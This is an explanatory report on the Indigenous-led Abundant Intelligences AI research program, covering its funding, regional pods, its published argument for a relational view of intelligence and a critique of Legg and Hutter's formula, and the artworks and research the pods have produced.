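# Abundant Intelligences: what the Indigenous AI research program has produced and how it has been received

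## What Abundant Intelligences is and what it set out to produce

Abundant Intelligences is an Indigenous-led research program on artificial intelligence (AI). Its directors are Jason Edward Lewis, a professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal, and Hēmi Whaanga, a linguist at Massey University in New Zealand. Their main grant, from the Canadian government, runs from March 2023 to February 2029. The team works with Indigenous communities in Canada, the United States and New Zealand to imagine, design and eventually build AI systems that start from those communities' knowledge.

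The program uses "Indigenous knowledge (IK) system" to mean the body of knowledge that a specific Indigenous people has built up and passes on, often through story, song, ceremony and practice as well as text. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) add in the program's main paper, *Abundant intelligences*, that such systems have produced long-lasting practices for keeping a community thriving. They use "abundance" to mean knowledge practices based on regeneration, generosity and reciprocity, in contrast to scarcity and extraction. They trace AI's failings to its epistemology (its account of what counts as knowledge and how people gain and check it), particularly to the habit of treating intelligence as a property of a single agent.

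### From a 2018 essay to a federal grant

The program grew out of "Making Kin with the Machines", an essay Lewis published in 2018 with Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite. The four drew on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakȟóta ideas about relationship to ask how people might place AI within a circle of human and other-than-human relations. In similar work two years earlier, Angie Abdilla and Robert Fitch had compared Aboriginal Songlines, which map territory orally, with the pattern recognition that roboticists develop.

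Lewis and colleagues credit both strands with leading to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence (IP AI) workshops of 2019 and the position paper of 2020. According to InterAccess' *Indigenous AI*, the IP AI group asked what relationship people should have with AI and how Indigenous epistemologies could shape the global conversation about technology. OCAD University says many of the workshop participants then helped write the grant proposal for Abundant Intelligences and joined its team. Whaanga, Kite, the neuroscientist Melanie Cheung and the computer scientist Jason Leigh all signed the position paper and later took part in Abundant Intelligences.

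The proposal went to the New Frontiers in Research Fund (NFRF), a Canadian federal fund for high-risk, interdisciplinary research with international partners. The fund's *2022 Transformation Competition* set a final deadline of September 21, 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. McGill University's *$3.2 million for McGill Research from the New Frontiers in Research Fund* (2023) reports that the ministers announced the results on April 25, 2023, about eight weeks after the grant officially began. The first residency followed in May and June at the Montalvo Art Center, and Abundant Intelligences' *Montalvo Residency Report* names the 2019 workshops as its inspiration.

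*Making space for Indigenous AI*, an article in The Eastern Door, a newspaper from the Mohawk territory of Kahnawake, traces the 2024 paper to the research and writing the team had done for its funding application. The paper is therefore a good guide to what the program intended, but much weaker evidence of what it achieved.

### Money and people

Published figures for the main grant range from $17 million to $23 million, mainly because some are in US dollars and others in Canadian dollars. The grant is worth between C$22 million and C$23 million: the New Frontiers in Research Fund's *Indigenous-Led AI* gives the amount as more than C$22 million, and OCAD University gives it as nearly C$23 million. The University of Hawaiʻi (2023) rounded it up to C$23 million and included the US equivalent, about US$17 million. Big Island Now's *$17M grant to improve AI through Indigenous knowledge includes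 UH teams* gave only the US figure.

This was close to the fund's maximum. The competition offered each project between C$2 million and C$4 million a year for six years, up to C$24 million in total, and six projects won. Those limits included indirect costs, the overheads that universities charge for hosting research. If the announced total also includes them, the researchers receive somewhat less.

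Three other funders have contributed:

- The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), Canada's federal funder for those fields, awarded a Partnership Grant. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge it by number and give no amount.
- The MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy, gave US$500,000, or roughly C$680,000 at the University of Hawaiʻi's exchange rate. The MacArthur Foundation's *Concordia University* grant entry describes flexible support over three years and seven months from 2023, which puts the end of the money somewhere between mid-2026 and mid-2027.
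- New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) is paying NZ$1 million for that country's participation. MBIE's *Catalyst* page gives the contract dates as June 1, 2024 to May 31, 2028, with Massey University as host.

Leaving aside the SSHRC grant, the NFRF supplies more than nine-tenths of the money.

The team has grown since the award. In 2023 the NFRF counted 37 co-investigators and collaborators, most of them Indigenous, from eight universities and 12 Indigenous community-based organizations. Abundant Intelligences later counted 48 people at 13 universities and research institutes and eight community-based organizations. These counts suggest that only the academic side grew, though they may define community organizations differently. Lewis and colleagues report that the members come from 16 Indigenous communities across New Zealand, North America, the Pacific and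 Africa.

Abundant Intelligences also has partners outside its team. Those listed on its *Partners* page include Mila, the Montreal AI institute; Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that works on language revitalization; and the Native BioData Consortium, which plans to store biological samples on sovereign Native American land. These organizations run their own projects, so a partner's work counts as a result of Abundant Intelligences only if the program's people or money went into it.

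### Three questions, three axes

The team set itself three research questions: how to adapt existing advanced computing methods and bring them into Indigenous Knowledge systems, how to develop new computing practices within Indigenous contexts so that communities flourish, and how to use what it learns to help steer AI in general toward a more humane future. The first two could have purely local answers, but the third is far more ambitious because it requires people outside the program to change what they do.

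The program divides the work meant to answer these questions into three axes. In the Integrations axis, participants look for ways to combine IK frameworks with those that AI researchers already use. Much of this is slow groundwork, because people from very different traditions need to trust one another and find a common language before they can build anything. The Imaginaries axis produces future imaginaries, which are shared visions of the future that a group uses to motivate change in the present. These visions come mainly from group workshops, and designers then turn them into speculative designs. The Intelligences axis covers technical problems and prototypes.

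For that last axis Lewis and colleagues chose five areas where they think AI researchers and Indigenous communities both stand to gain:

- language technology for languages with little recorded data
- storytelling, including interactive narratives and software that better understands the stories people tell
- environmental stewardship
- multi-agent systems, in which several programs or people interact, with goals they reach by consensus
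- "socio-neuro AI", which models how people draw on their social and cultural surroundings to learn and decide

### The pods

Most of the work happens in pods, regional research groups that each operate out of a lab and collaborate with local Indigenous communities. The program started with three: a joint Blackfoot and Mohawk pod at the University of Lethbridge in Alberta, one in Hawaiʻi and one in New Zealand. *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation by Whaanga, Witehira and colleagues for the 2024 electronic-art symposium ISEA, still listed three formal pods, with two more in development. The main paper, published in October 2024, lists four, with the addition of Kite's Lakȟóta pod at Bard College in New York State.

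By October 2025 the Hess Gallery's *Abundant Memory, Relational Intelligence* exhibition page described the Niitsitapi (Blackfoot) Pod as one of five. The gallery does not name the other four, but the fifth is very probably a Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) pod that separated from the Blackfoot one. The 2024 paper already divided the joint pod between Lethbridge and Western University in Ontario. Jackson 2bears, the Mohawk artist whom the NFRF had introduced as the joint pod's future leader, has since moved east to Western, where his *Dr Jackson Leween* profile lists him as director of the Onkwehonwe Research Environment, the lab that had hosted the joint pod. The Niitsitapi Pod is now housed in a different lab in Lethbridge, the Centre for Indigenous Arts Research & Technology. The University of Lethbridge lists Leroy Little Bear and Jacqueline Rice as the co-investigators leading it, and Amethyst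 First Rider and Christine Clark as its co-chairs.

On that reading the five current pods, with the plans Lewis and colleagues described for them in 2024, are these:

| Pod | Base | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Niitsitapi | University of Lethbridge, Alberta | Methods for bringing Blackfoot stories into AI systems; virtual environments with culturally important places |
| Haudenosaunee | Western University, Ontario | The same plan, for Haudenosaunee stories |
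| Ka Hawaiʻi Pae ʻĀina | Create(x) lab, University of Hawaiʻi West Oʻahu | Decision tools for soil health |
| Aotearoa | Wellington and Palmerston North, New Zealand | AI for Māori language, culture, wellbeing and kinship |
| Wíhaŋble S'a | Bard College, New York State | Lakȟóta protocols for wearable technology; joint creation by AI and human dreamers |

If the fifth pod came from splitting an existing one, the program has added only one new region since it began. The founding plan was to add at least three pods by 2029, for a total of at least six.

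### How a pod is supposed to work

The pods combine statistics and qualitative research with research-creation, in which making art or designs is part of the method as well as a result. Lewis has worked this way for more than 20 years (Education News Canada, 2025). An installation or a piece of quillwork can therefore be a research result, and a reader who looks only for software and journal articles will miss much of the program's output.

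Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them and data they help produce, applies throughout the program. Lewis and colleagues rely on the OCAP principles (Ownership, Control, Access and Possession), which come from First Nations in Canada, and the CARE principles (Collective benefit, Authority to control, Responsibility and Ethics), which come from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance. The team also planned cultural property agreements under which communities keep their rights in what they share and have a say in how others use it. A community could therefore help build a dataset and then decline to release it, so a pod with no public download may still have produced something.

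The paper gives a method for daily work in six phases: understand, imagine, formalize, develop, implement and integrate. The phases are meant to run in order, though they overlap in practice. Lewis and colleagues describe them in general terms. The example that follows applies them to the Hawaiian pod's soil-health tool, which was still a plan when they wrote about it, so it shows how the plan fits the method rather than what happened.

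The idea goes back to the 2018 essay, which coined "ʻĀIna" by combining "AI" with *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land. The pod objects that existing agricultural software advises farmers on how to get the most out of the soil but ignores the relationship between soil and people. The team would first seek to *understand* the alternative by listening to practitioners of ancestral Hawaiian agriculture, for whom *aloha ʻāina* is reverence for a living landscape and *ʻāina momona* is the deliberate cultivation of abundance. Community members, artists and scientists would then *imagine* the tool by working out together what advice based on these ideas might look like. One possibility in the plan is a room surrounded by screens that show Hawaiian and Western landscape data in a single picture.

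Next the team has to *formalize* the knowledge by identifying its main concepts and relationships and encoding them in machine-readable form. For the soil tool, the same system would have to hold both laboratory measurements and the history of a landscape and its ties to other landscapes, which Hawaiians preserve in cultural practice. The team would then *develop* datasets, models and algorithms from this material and *implement* a prototype, which knowledge holders would test and correct over several rounds. In the last phase, *integrate*, the tool would enter ordinary use in the community and support decisions about the land without displacing existing practice.

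Formalizing looks like by far the hardest step. Lewis and colleagues insist that IK keeps the complexity of lived experience, whereas Western science seeks abstract and universal principles. But encoding knowledge for a computer is itself a kind of abstraction, so something will probably be lost. They propose having knowledge holders check the results, which should catch errors but cannot guarantee that a faithful encoding exists. The paper also doesn't specify a model or dataset for the soil tool, or a test that would show the tool gives better advice than the software it is meant to improve on.

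The three say their most significant risk is that joining IK and computing may prove too difficult, or may fail to change AI research in the way they hope. They also expect trouble maintaining relations across so many cultures and institutions, and acknowledge that many communities have good historical reasons to be wary of sharing knowledge with universities and companies.

### What it promised, and by when

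Abundant Intelligences lists six anticipated outcomes on its website. In slightly plainer words they are:

1. new methods that combine Indigenous and computational approaches
2. visions of future AI systems with a grounding in Indigenous thought
3. guidelines for Indigenous-centred AI design
4. AI systems that the team has designed and prototyped with those guidelines
5. a network of respectful, reciprocal relationships among Indigenous communities, scholars and AI researchers
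6. a significant increase in the number of Indigenous people with the training to engage with AI from within their own cultures, along with more capacity to build such systems and greater sovereignty over them

None of these has a number or a baseline, so nobody can say exactly how large an increase in trained people would be "significant". The fourth depends on the third, so a prototype that a pod builds before the guidelines exist may be valuable, but strictly speaking it is not what the list describes.

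Lewis and colleagues also list what they would still consider worthwhile if the results fell short: the network, the trained people, a wider range of people and ideas within AI research, and some experimental models for handling data sovereignty. The list doesn't include working AI systems, so by its directors' own standard, the program could produce no usable technology and still have been worth doing. A funder who had read the fourth outcome might disagree.

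All three axes stay active for the full six years, but the emphasis shifts from Integrations in years 1 and 2 to Imaginaries in years 3 and 4, then Intelligences in years 5 and 6. The grant year begins on March 1, so December 2026 falls in year 4, and the period centred on technical work starts in March 2027. Having few finished prototypes at this stage would be consistent with the schedule, but missing methods would be harder to excuse because the phase devoted to them ended in February 2025.

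## Its published argument about intelligence and how others have responded

The program's argument about intelligence rests almost entirely on one article. Lewis and two colleagues submitted *Abundant intelligences* to the journal *AI & Society* in May 2024, and it appeared online that October and in print in 2025. It is a research agenda that includes no experiments and uses no data, so readers have to judge it on its reasoning.

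### From epistemology to Indigenous AI

Lewis and colleagues begin by claiming that AI has an epistemology problem, not an ethics problem. Their idea seems to be that rules and review boards come too late if engineers start from a mistaken picture of people. In that picture, the user is an individual who puts her own well-being first, culture is a by-product of something more basic, text makes sense apart from its context, and only instrumental reasoning produces useful knowledge. Engineers who work from this picture overlook trust, care and community, which Lewis and colleagues consider fundamental to how intelligence operates.

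The contrast with ethics is probably too sharp. The harms they list include economic inequality and inescapable surveillance, and a company with a flawless theory of knowledge might still spy on people for profit. They are more careful in the abstract, where they blame Western rationalist epistemologies only "in part".

Lewis and colleagues discuss a definition of intelligence as the quality that lets an entity function "appropriately and with foresight" in its environment. They reply that nobody can say what is appropriate without knowing the culture of the people who live there. They also cite the historian Lorraine Daston, who found that calculation stopped counting as intelligent once people mechanized it. What a society calls intelligent thus depends partly on who or what does the work.

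They propose replacing these definitions with a relational view, in which intelligence arises from relations among people, other beings and places rather than belonging to one agent. They quote Leroy Little Bear, who co-leads the Niitsitapi Pod and compares the human brain to a radio parked on one station while animals, rocks and trees broadcast on all the others. Many IK systems have protocols for dealing with such non-human relations, so the three conclude that AI researchers should design from within those systems.

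That conclusion needs more support. Someone could arrive at the relational view through other work, such as that of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom the paper cites. The paper claims only that Indigenous knowledge systems offer "one way" to rebuild AI's foundations, which is defensible. But it also claims to show this, which it can't do without a working system.

### Intelligence as a formula

Lewis and colleagues complain that most AI researchers never define intelligence at all. The main exception they discuss is the work of two computer scientists, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn the definition into a formula:

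Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. A coin-guessing game is one example and chess is another.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
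- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count for most.

Υ is the agent's universal intelligence. The chess computer Deep Blue earns high reward in one environment and little in others, so its score is very low. No one can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore offer it as a definition rather than a practical test.

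Lewis and colleagues grant that this definition comes close to their own view, since it makes intelligence depend on how an agent and its environment interact. They object that it still assigns intelligence to a self-contained agent and leaves out the web of relations that existed before the agent arrived. Legg and Hutter would accept at least the first point, since they write that practically all definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual who interacts with something external.

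The objection has a basis in the formula, where the score Υ is a function of the agent π alone. Family, language and land can appear only as part of μ, the environment in which the agent earns its reward. A canoe navigator who depends on her crew would get an individual score, and the crew would count as part of her environment.

The formula also takes reward as given, whereas Lewis and colleagues want to know who decides which actions a community values. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system to do the interpreting. They include that system in the environment for convenience, but people from different cultures may disagree about the interpretation.

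The weights may be the most vulnerable point, although the paper never discusses them. If one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one gets a weighted total of about 0.113, while an agent that scores 0.5 and 1.0 gets about 0.063. A society with a language, a history and obligations between families would take far more than 10 bits to describe, so competence in it would add almost nothing to Υ. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether a human would score very highly compared with some machine learning algorithms.

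In another respect the objection is mistaken, because nothing in the formula requires π to be one person or one machine. Legg and Hutter place no limits on what goes on inside the agent, so a village council could be π if it takes in observations and acts. Somebody would still have to draw a boundary around the council and reduce its aims to a single number. Lewis and colleagues would surely dislike both steps, but that is a narrower complaint than the one they make. They also offer no measure of their own, so the relational view provides no way to tell which of two systems is more intelligent.

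### The charge of racist ancestry

Lewis and colleagues also make a more serious accusation, that Legg and Hutter's conception of intelligence "relies heavily" on a framework of racial hierarchy. They write that Legg and Hutter drew their definition from a public statement that Linda Gottfredson published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994. The statement describes intelligence as a general capability for reasoning, planning and learning, but it also makes claims about differences in average IQ between racial groups. Gottfredson sent it to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 did not respond. Twenty of the signatories, including Gottfredson, had received money from the Pioneer Fund, the main funder of studies that set out to prove Black people genetically inferior.

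The text of *Universal Intelligence* does not support this. Legg and Hutter build their informal definition from ten others, including those of Alfred Binet, David Wechsler and the American Psychological Association, and compare it with Gottfredson's only afterwards. The formula comes from an ordering of agents that Hutter had devised for AIXI, his theoretical model of a perfect learning agent, and does not involve IQ or human groups. They also reject IQ as a model for measuring machines, because an IQ score only compares a person with a population. If Gottfredson had never published her statement, the formula would almost certainly be the same.

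Legg and Hutter still deserve some criticism for citing Gottfredson's publication as evidence of scientific consensus and calling her definition fairly mainstream because 52 experts signed it, without mentioning the 48 who refused. Lewis and colleagues report that the pair expressed partial disagreement with her, but the version that Legg and Hutter put online in December 2007 describes the two definitions as "not in conflict".

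The correction does not affect a historical argument by the philosopher Stephen Cave, whom Lewis and colleagues also cite, that people used the idea of intelligence as a single measurable quantity to justify colonial rule and eugenics. The formula does place every possible agent on one scale. That history does not make the formula wrong, but it is a good reason to be wary if anyone ever applies such a ranking to human beings.

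### Capable systems and whose interests they serve

Lewis and colleagues also make the empirical claim that gaps in mainstream research lead to "brittle solutions that fail on encounter with real-world situations". Their evidence for severe flaws in AI systems dates from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT, and covers subjects such as biased word associations and scores that predict reoffending. Most of it concerns unfairness rather than brittleness.

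"Brittle" is no longer a good general description of AI. By late 2026, systems from the mainstream tradition solve research-level mathematics problems and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they still make serious mistakes and developers cannot fully control them. Any flaws in the tradition's individualist assumptions evidently did not stop engineers from building broadly competent systems.

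A narrower version of the claim, that these systems do badly where written data are scarce and meaning depends on local practice, remains open. In Concordia University's *A new research program led by Concordia is Indigenizing artificial intelligence*, a press release about the paper, Lewis says that ethical collection yields tiny amounts of data compared with what large companies use. He hopes this will push researchers toward new methods for small languages. A pod could test the narrower claim by comparing its own model with a leading commercial one on the same language, but the paper reports no such comparison.

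This leaves open whose knowledge and interests AI serves. *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* (Sapignoli and Hudson, 2026) describes how Angitū, a Māori performing group, used ChatGPT to compose part of a haka about AI for a national festival in 2025 and then refined the words. The model was evidently good enough to be useful in a Māori art form, but Angitū controlled only the haka, not the model or the data behind it. The question of whose knowledge and interests AI serves becomes more pressing as systems become more capable, because people rely on them for more things. The case for Indigenous control doesn't require AI to be incompetent, and it would be stronger if its advocates dropped that premise.

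### Refusal and other positions

Some critics share many of these complaints but conclude that AI should be rejected. Lewis and colleagues cite Dan McQuillan as someone who would dismiss AI systems altogether, and they mention related calls for "decomputerization", or reducing society's dependence on computers. They reply that staying out only strengthens existing elites, because normal research continues without an alternative, and that Indigenous people should not leave the work to non-Indigenous leaders. "We're not boosters," Lewis told The Eastern Door, but he expects AI to happen regardless and would rather his team develop its own approach than ignore it.

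This answer is reasonable if a refusal by Indigenous researchers to take part would not slow AI down, which seems likely. It is weaker against the environmental objection, since a pod that trains or runs models also uses energy. Sapignoli and Hudson also point out that Indigenous-led projects operate within existing AI infrastructure, so inclusion may come with continued dependence on infrastructure that belongs to others.

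Lewis and colleagues are closer to feminist AI, a movement they trace to the computer scientist Alison Adam's critique of AI's conservative foundations. Feminist researchers also question what counts as intelligence, and many want to change AI from within the field. Abundant Intelligences differs mainly in its Indigenous leadership and the place it gives to land and non-human beings.

*Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) takes a more technical approach. Alignment here means teaching a language model to behave in line with desired values. Varshney, a researcher at IBM, argues that alignment becomes colonial when a powerful company treats its own Western ethics as universally correct. He wants developers to open up their models, involve society in the work and include knowledge that colonialism excluded. He starts from Hindu moral philosophy, especially *viśeṣa-dharma*, or notions of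 right and wrong that depend on context.

Communities could apply this approach to existing models. Varshney gives the example of Jacaranda Health, which continued training the open model Llama 2 on 322 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of Kiswahili and then tuned it to answer questions about health and farming in East Africa. This required no new theory of intelligence, so it is cheaper and easier to test than what Abundant Intelligences proposes. But the two approaches may conflict over openness. Varshney draws on scholars who see open access to excluded knowledge as a way to decolonize, while the OCAP and CARE principles support a community that wants to keep its knowledge closed.

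Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty focus mostly on who governs data rather than on what intelligence is. Sapignoli and Hudson trace their movement from a first workshop in 2015 to a conference of about 300 people in Canberra in 2025 and a 2026 meeting on AI in Mexico City. Governments and international bodies have written the CARE principles into policy frameworks, and adopting them doesn't require a position on relational epistemology. Abundant Intelligences accepts these principles but wants Indigenous knowledge to change how engineers design systems, as well as the terms on which they get data. The design goal distinguishes the program, but it is also the part of its argument with the least evidence.

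### Other publications and reception

The program has published little else that develops the argument. Besides the 2024 ISEA presentation on Indigenous protocol, the symposium's archive holds abstracts for a panel by Whaanga, Witehira, Anderson and Lewis and for an institutional presentation on Indigenous knowledges and AI. Both abstracts largely repeat the main paper's description of the program. *Tikanga in technology* (Whaanga, Hudson and Anderson, 2025) includes a section called "Ātea and Abundant Intelligences", but they prepared the report for the University of Waikato as part of another project, so it counts as related work by a member and not as a result of the program.

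Good citation figures are hard to find. A copy of the main article's PhilPapers entry that seems to date from early 2025 lists no citations and 14 downloads. Those figures are unremarkable for a philosophy index a few months after publication, and they do not show how widely the article had been cited or downloaded by late 2026. The University of Waikato includes the article in a list of resources on Indigenous AI.

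Sapignoli and Hudson make the fullest academic use of the program, studying it as one of several Indigenous-led initiatives and citing Lewis and colleagues among writers who advocate relational, place-based AI. They treat the program as an example of a movement and do not test its account of intelligence. They are not complete outsiders, since Maui Hudson co-wrote the CARE principles and the article draws on his professional work within these networks.

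Related ideas have appeared elsewhere, though the resemblance does not show that the program influenced them. Kim and Ghebreab (2025), in *The Cloud Weaving Model for AI development*, found that standard frameworks could not express the problems they met in pilot projects with marginalized communities. They built another framework, inspired partly by Indigenous knowledge, that uses clouds, spiders, threads, webs and weather as metaphors. The more technical *IKTRACE* (2026) presents software that finds and classifies representations of Indigenous knowledge in academic papers, in response to priorities set out by Inuit partners. This work resembles the "formalize" phase of the program's method, but the software analyzes texts about Indigenous knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, and community members have not yet validated the results.

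*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) included a summary by Muriam Fancy of the 2018 essay that preceded the program. Fancy presented relationality as one of the essay's core principles.

Press coverage has been friendly and mostly derivative. Academica's *Concordia-led research program applies Indigenous knowledge systems to reconceptualize AI* repeats the university's claim that AI's trajectory is inherently biased against non-Western thinking. *Away from Western bias*, an article on a weather website, repeats the hopes for small, ethically collected datasets. The Eastern Door's interview is more useful because Lewis responds to people who disagree with him.

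### Objections and conceded risks

There seems to be no sustained published critique of the program yet, though one could easily exist in a less visible journal. The closest is a general warning about essentialism from Sapignoli and Hudson, who argue that presenting Indigenous peoples solely as an alternative to non-Indigenous technology risks "othering" them and hides the exchange that already takes place. They do not direct this warning at Abundant Intelligences, and they seem to approve of Lewis's description of "Indigenous" as "living and dynamic connective tissue", which they quote.

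In the main paper, Lewis and colleagues guard against essentialism about Indigenous people by denying that they share a single set of values and noting that Indigenous knowledge systems include observation and hypothesis testing. They are less careful about the West, blaming engineers' blindness on Cartesian dualism, monotheism and computational reductionism. Yet the psychologist Anne Anastasi, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defined intelligence as the abilities a person needs to survive and advance "within a particular culture". No published critic appears to have raised this point, or the next two.

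One concern is that the program could end up helping companies extract Indigenous knowledge. Lewis and colleagues rely on cultural property agreements to prevent this, but these agreements bind only those who sign them. Their third research question is about improving AI in general, and any company can read a published method. As the program gains influence on mainstream AI, communities will have less control over what others do with the ideas.

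The paper also does not specify what a relational system would do that an ordinary multi-agent system with good cultural data would not. Until a pod builds both and compares them, it will be hard to tell whether the theory contributed anything.

Lewis and colleagues themselves acknowledge the risk that IK and computing may prove too hard to join. The 2014 article *Using Modern Technologies to Capture and Share Indigenous Astronomical Knowledge* gives some reason to take this risk seriously, since it argues that digital technology cannot overcome the distortion caused by taking knowledge out of its setting. Lewis and colleagues also expect difficult discussions about intellectual property and about what members may share, even within the program.

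Lewis and colleagues answer that the attempt is worthwhile even if it fails, because it would reveal the limits of what a computer can represent. That is fair if someone can recognize those limits when they reach them, but the paper gives no criterion for deciding that a computer cannot represent a given piece of knowledge. The team could just as easily blame a failed prototype on a lack of money or time, or on a poor choice of method.

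## Artworks, prototypes and training from the pods

Any relational AI system that the program builds and compares with an ordinary one will come from a pod. So far the pods have mostly produced art, student research and public discussion. AI is a working part of only a few of the artworks, and other funders provided most of the known money for those.

### The Blackfoot exhibition in Lethbridge

Of the pods, the Niitsitapi Pod has produced the most work that the program clearly funded. After two years of work, its artists exhibited *Abundant Memory, Relational Intelligence* at the University of Lethbridge from October 17, 2025 to January 23, 2026. The Hess Gallery names nine of them: Walker English, Amethyst First Rider, Kaiya Healy, Darby Herman, Blair Many Fingers, Payne Many Guns, Michelle Sylvestre, Nayan Velaskar and Serene Weasel Traveller. They showed quillwork, paintings, sound works,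 performance art, architectural designs, games and virtual environments. At least five were students, interns or recent graduates, so the exhibition also served as training.

The gallery credits the NFRF, SSHRC and the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which funds research infrastructure, with supporting the research behind the show. Whaanga and colleagues put the SSHRC grant at $3 million. They put the NFRF award at $26 million, so they are probably using New Zealand dollars, which would make the SSHRC grant about C$2.5 million.

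Elders direct the pod's research, according to its co-chair Christine Clark, and an advisory group of Elders and knowledge holders supported the artists throughout. Many Fingers told the University of Lethbridge that researchers consult the Elders at every step and that the Elders say what is appropriate to share. Unlike an ethics board that approves a proposal at the start, an Elder could presumably keep a story out of a game after the artist had begun building it. The pod doesn't seem to have described such a case, so outsiders can't tell how often the Elders refuse or what happens when they disagree with one another.

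Several of the works are about learning Blackfoot. Healy, a University of Alberta student, worked during an internship with her mentor, Velaskar, on virtual environments for learning the language by immersion. She demonstrated one unfinished project in Unity, a program for making video games. Herman, an undergraduate, designed a concept for a virtual-reality app in which learners step into memories of families speaking Blackfoot. When she presented it in November 2025, the Hess Gallery said she was interested in how AI could add learning supports, which suggests that the design did not yet include AI.

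Sylvestre, a doctoral student, made *AIPI, Clues, and Curious Minds*, a quiz modelled on the game show *Where in the World Is Carmen Sandiego?* Players follow clues about how culture, history and power shape AI, though nothing in the gallery's description suggests that the quiz itself runs on an AI model. Many Fingers, a master's student who studies how sacred sites represent Blackfoot history, displayed a research framework called Niitóyis. He led sessions in which visitors made a tipi craft while listening to related stories. He and English also spoke in the University of Lethbridge's free public *Art Now* (2025) series.

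The artists have started on the virtual environments that Abundant Intelligences planned for this pod. The plan also included AI that learns from Blackfoot stories, but no published description of the exhibited works mentions a trained model. The artists and Elders may still have learned from the exhibition what they want from AI, which is a legitimate result of research-creation. But because the exhibition apparently included no such model, it cannot show whether learning from Blackfoot stories changes how a model behaves.

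The lab that houses the pod also runs projects outside the program. One was BuffaloMech, a 2024 exhibition in which undergraduates used the buffalo to imagine Indigenous technologies.

### From dreams to a score

Suzanne Kite, who directs the Wíhaŋble S'a pod at Bard College, was an established artist before the program began. Her installation *Wičháȟpi Wóihaŋbleya* (*Dreamlike Star*, 2024) illustrates the method she brought to the pod. The MIT List Visual Arts Center's *List Projects 31* (2025) describes how she made the installation.

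Kite began by translating three months of her own dreams into images with a "shape kit" by the Lakȟóta designer Sadie Red Wing, a set of geometric symbols for things such as feathers, houses, lightning and clouds. Lakȟóta women traditionally used these shapes in quillwork. The kit's simple grammar lets a designer repeat, combine or reflect symbols. A hypothetical dream about a storm over a house, for example, might become a lightning symbol joined to a house symbol, with a mirror image of the pair underneath.

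Each week Kite sent new designs to an electronic embroidery machine in a New York gallery, and the machine stitched them onto a long roll of black fabric. She exhibited the roll as a separate work in 2023 and performed from it with other musicians. She then rearranged the groups of symbols into one compact score. In the installation, the score appears as small stones on a mirrored floor, an animated field of stars on a large screen and a print on the wall. Visitors also hear a poem layered with an orchestra's interpretation of the score.

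Kite can also perform the score with her body. She and the choreographer Olivia Camfield gave each symbol a movement. Kite traces a path among the stones until she reaches the center, then repeats the movements in reverse. Sensors on her body and on a long braid of hair record her movements. Software by Sean Hellfritsch uses the data to change the pitch of the sound and to distort or delay the sound and video.

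AI plays little or no part in Kite's 2024 piece. A person dreamed the dreams, chose the symbols and arranged them. Kite's earlier braid performances used machine learning to turn movement into sound and video, but the MIT gallery mentions only sensors and programmed effects in its description of the 2024 piece.

The program does not appear to have paid for it either. The American Composers Orchestra commissioned the orchestral version, which the Tucson Symphony Orchestra premiered in September 2024, and the MIT gallery's list of sponsors for the 2025 exhibition doesn't include Abundant Intelligences. Kite was already performing with the braid in 2019, four years before the grant. This work belongs to her own career, as does her appearance in the 2024 Whitney Biennial. In April 2026, students at the Bard center were preparing a sculpture for an exhibition at PS1, a New York museum, and it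 is less clear whether that work belongs to the program or to her own career.

### Research at the Bard center

At Bard, Kite is trying to turn this artistic practice into a method that others can use and study. She calls the method Dream to Design in *Handdreamers’ Role in the Reforming of the Pupil*. The essay also describes her as a co-director of Abundant Intelligences, a title that earlier accounts give only to Lewis and Whaanga.

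Her team treats each Lakȟóta symbol as a possible unit of a language and studies how symbols cluster, repeat or change across people's accounts of their dreams. A computer represents each symbol as an embedding, a list of numbers that act as coordinates in a many-dimensional space. Symbols with similar relationships lie close together. Lightning and cloud, for example, would be close if they often appeared with the same other symbols.

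Kite also holds that the meaning of a symbol is "never closed", because whoever receives a design has to interpret it. This fits poorly with the simplest kind of embedding, which gives a symbol the same position for everyone. The team could instead compute a new position for each dream or each interpreter, much as language models do for words in context. Kite's essay doesn't describe a dataset or a result, so it is unclear how far this work has got.

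A second project uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Rural Intelligence, a regional magazine, visited the center in March 2026 and reports that researchers there are testing whether beadwork puts people into a state that resembles dreaming. Machine learning helps them interpret the recordings faster. They do not seem to have published any results.

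Kite's definition of "dreaming" includes flow, or complete absorption in a task. Absorbed craftwork is close to a textbook case of flow, so the hypothesis could hardly fail under this definition and needs to be more specific. A stronger test would compare beaders both with sleepers and with people absorbed in another repetitive craft.

The center also wants to store brain and dream data on sovereign Indigenous land, under rules that elders set. In March 2026 it hoped to do this in the coming year, but the researchers were already using the EEG machine. Until that storage exists, the center can't fully practise the data sovereignty that the program requires.

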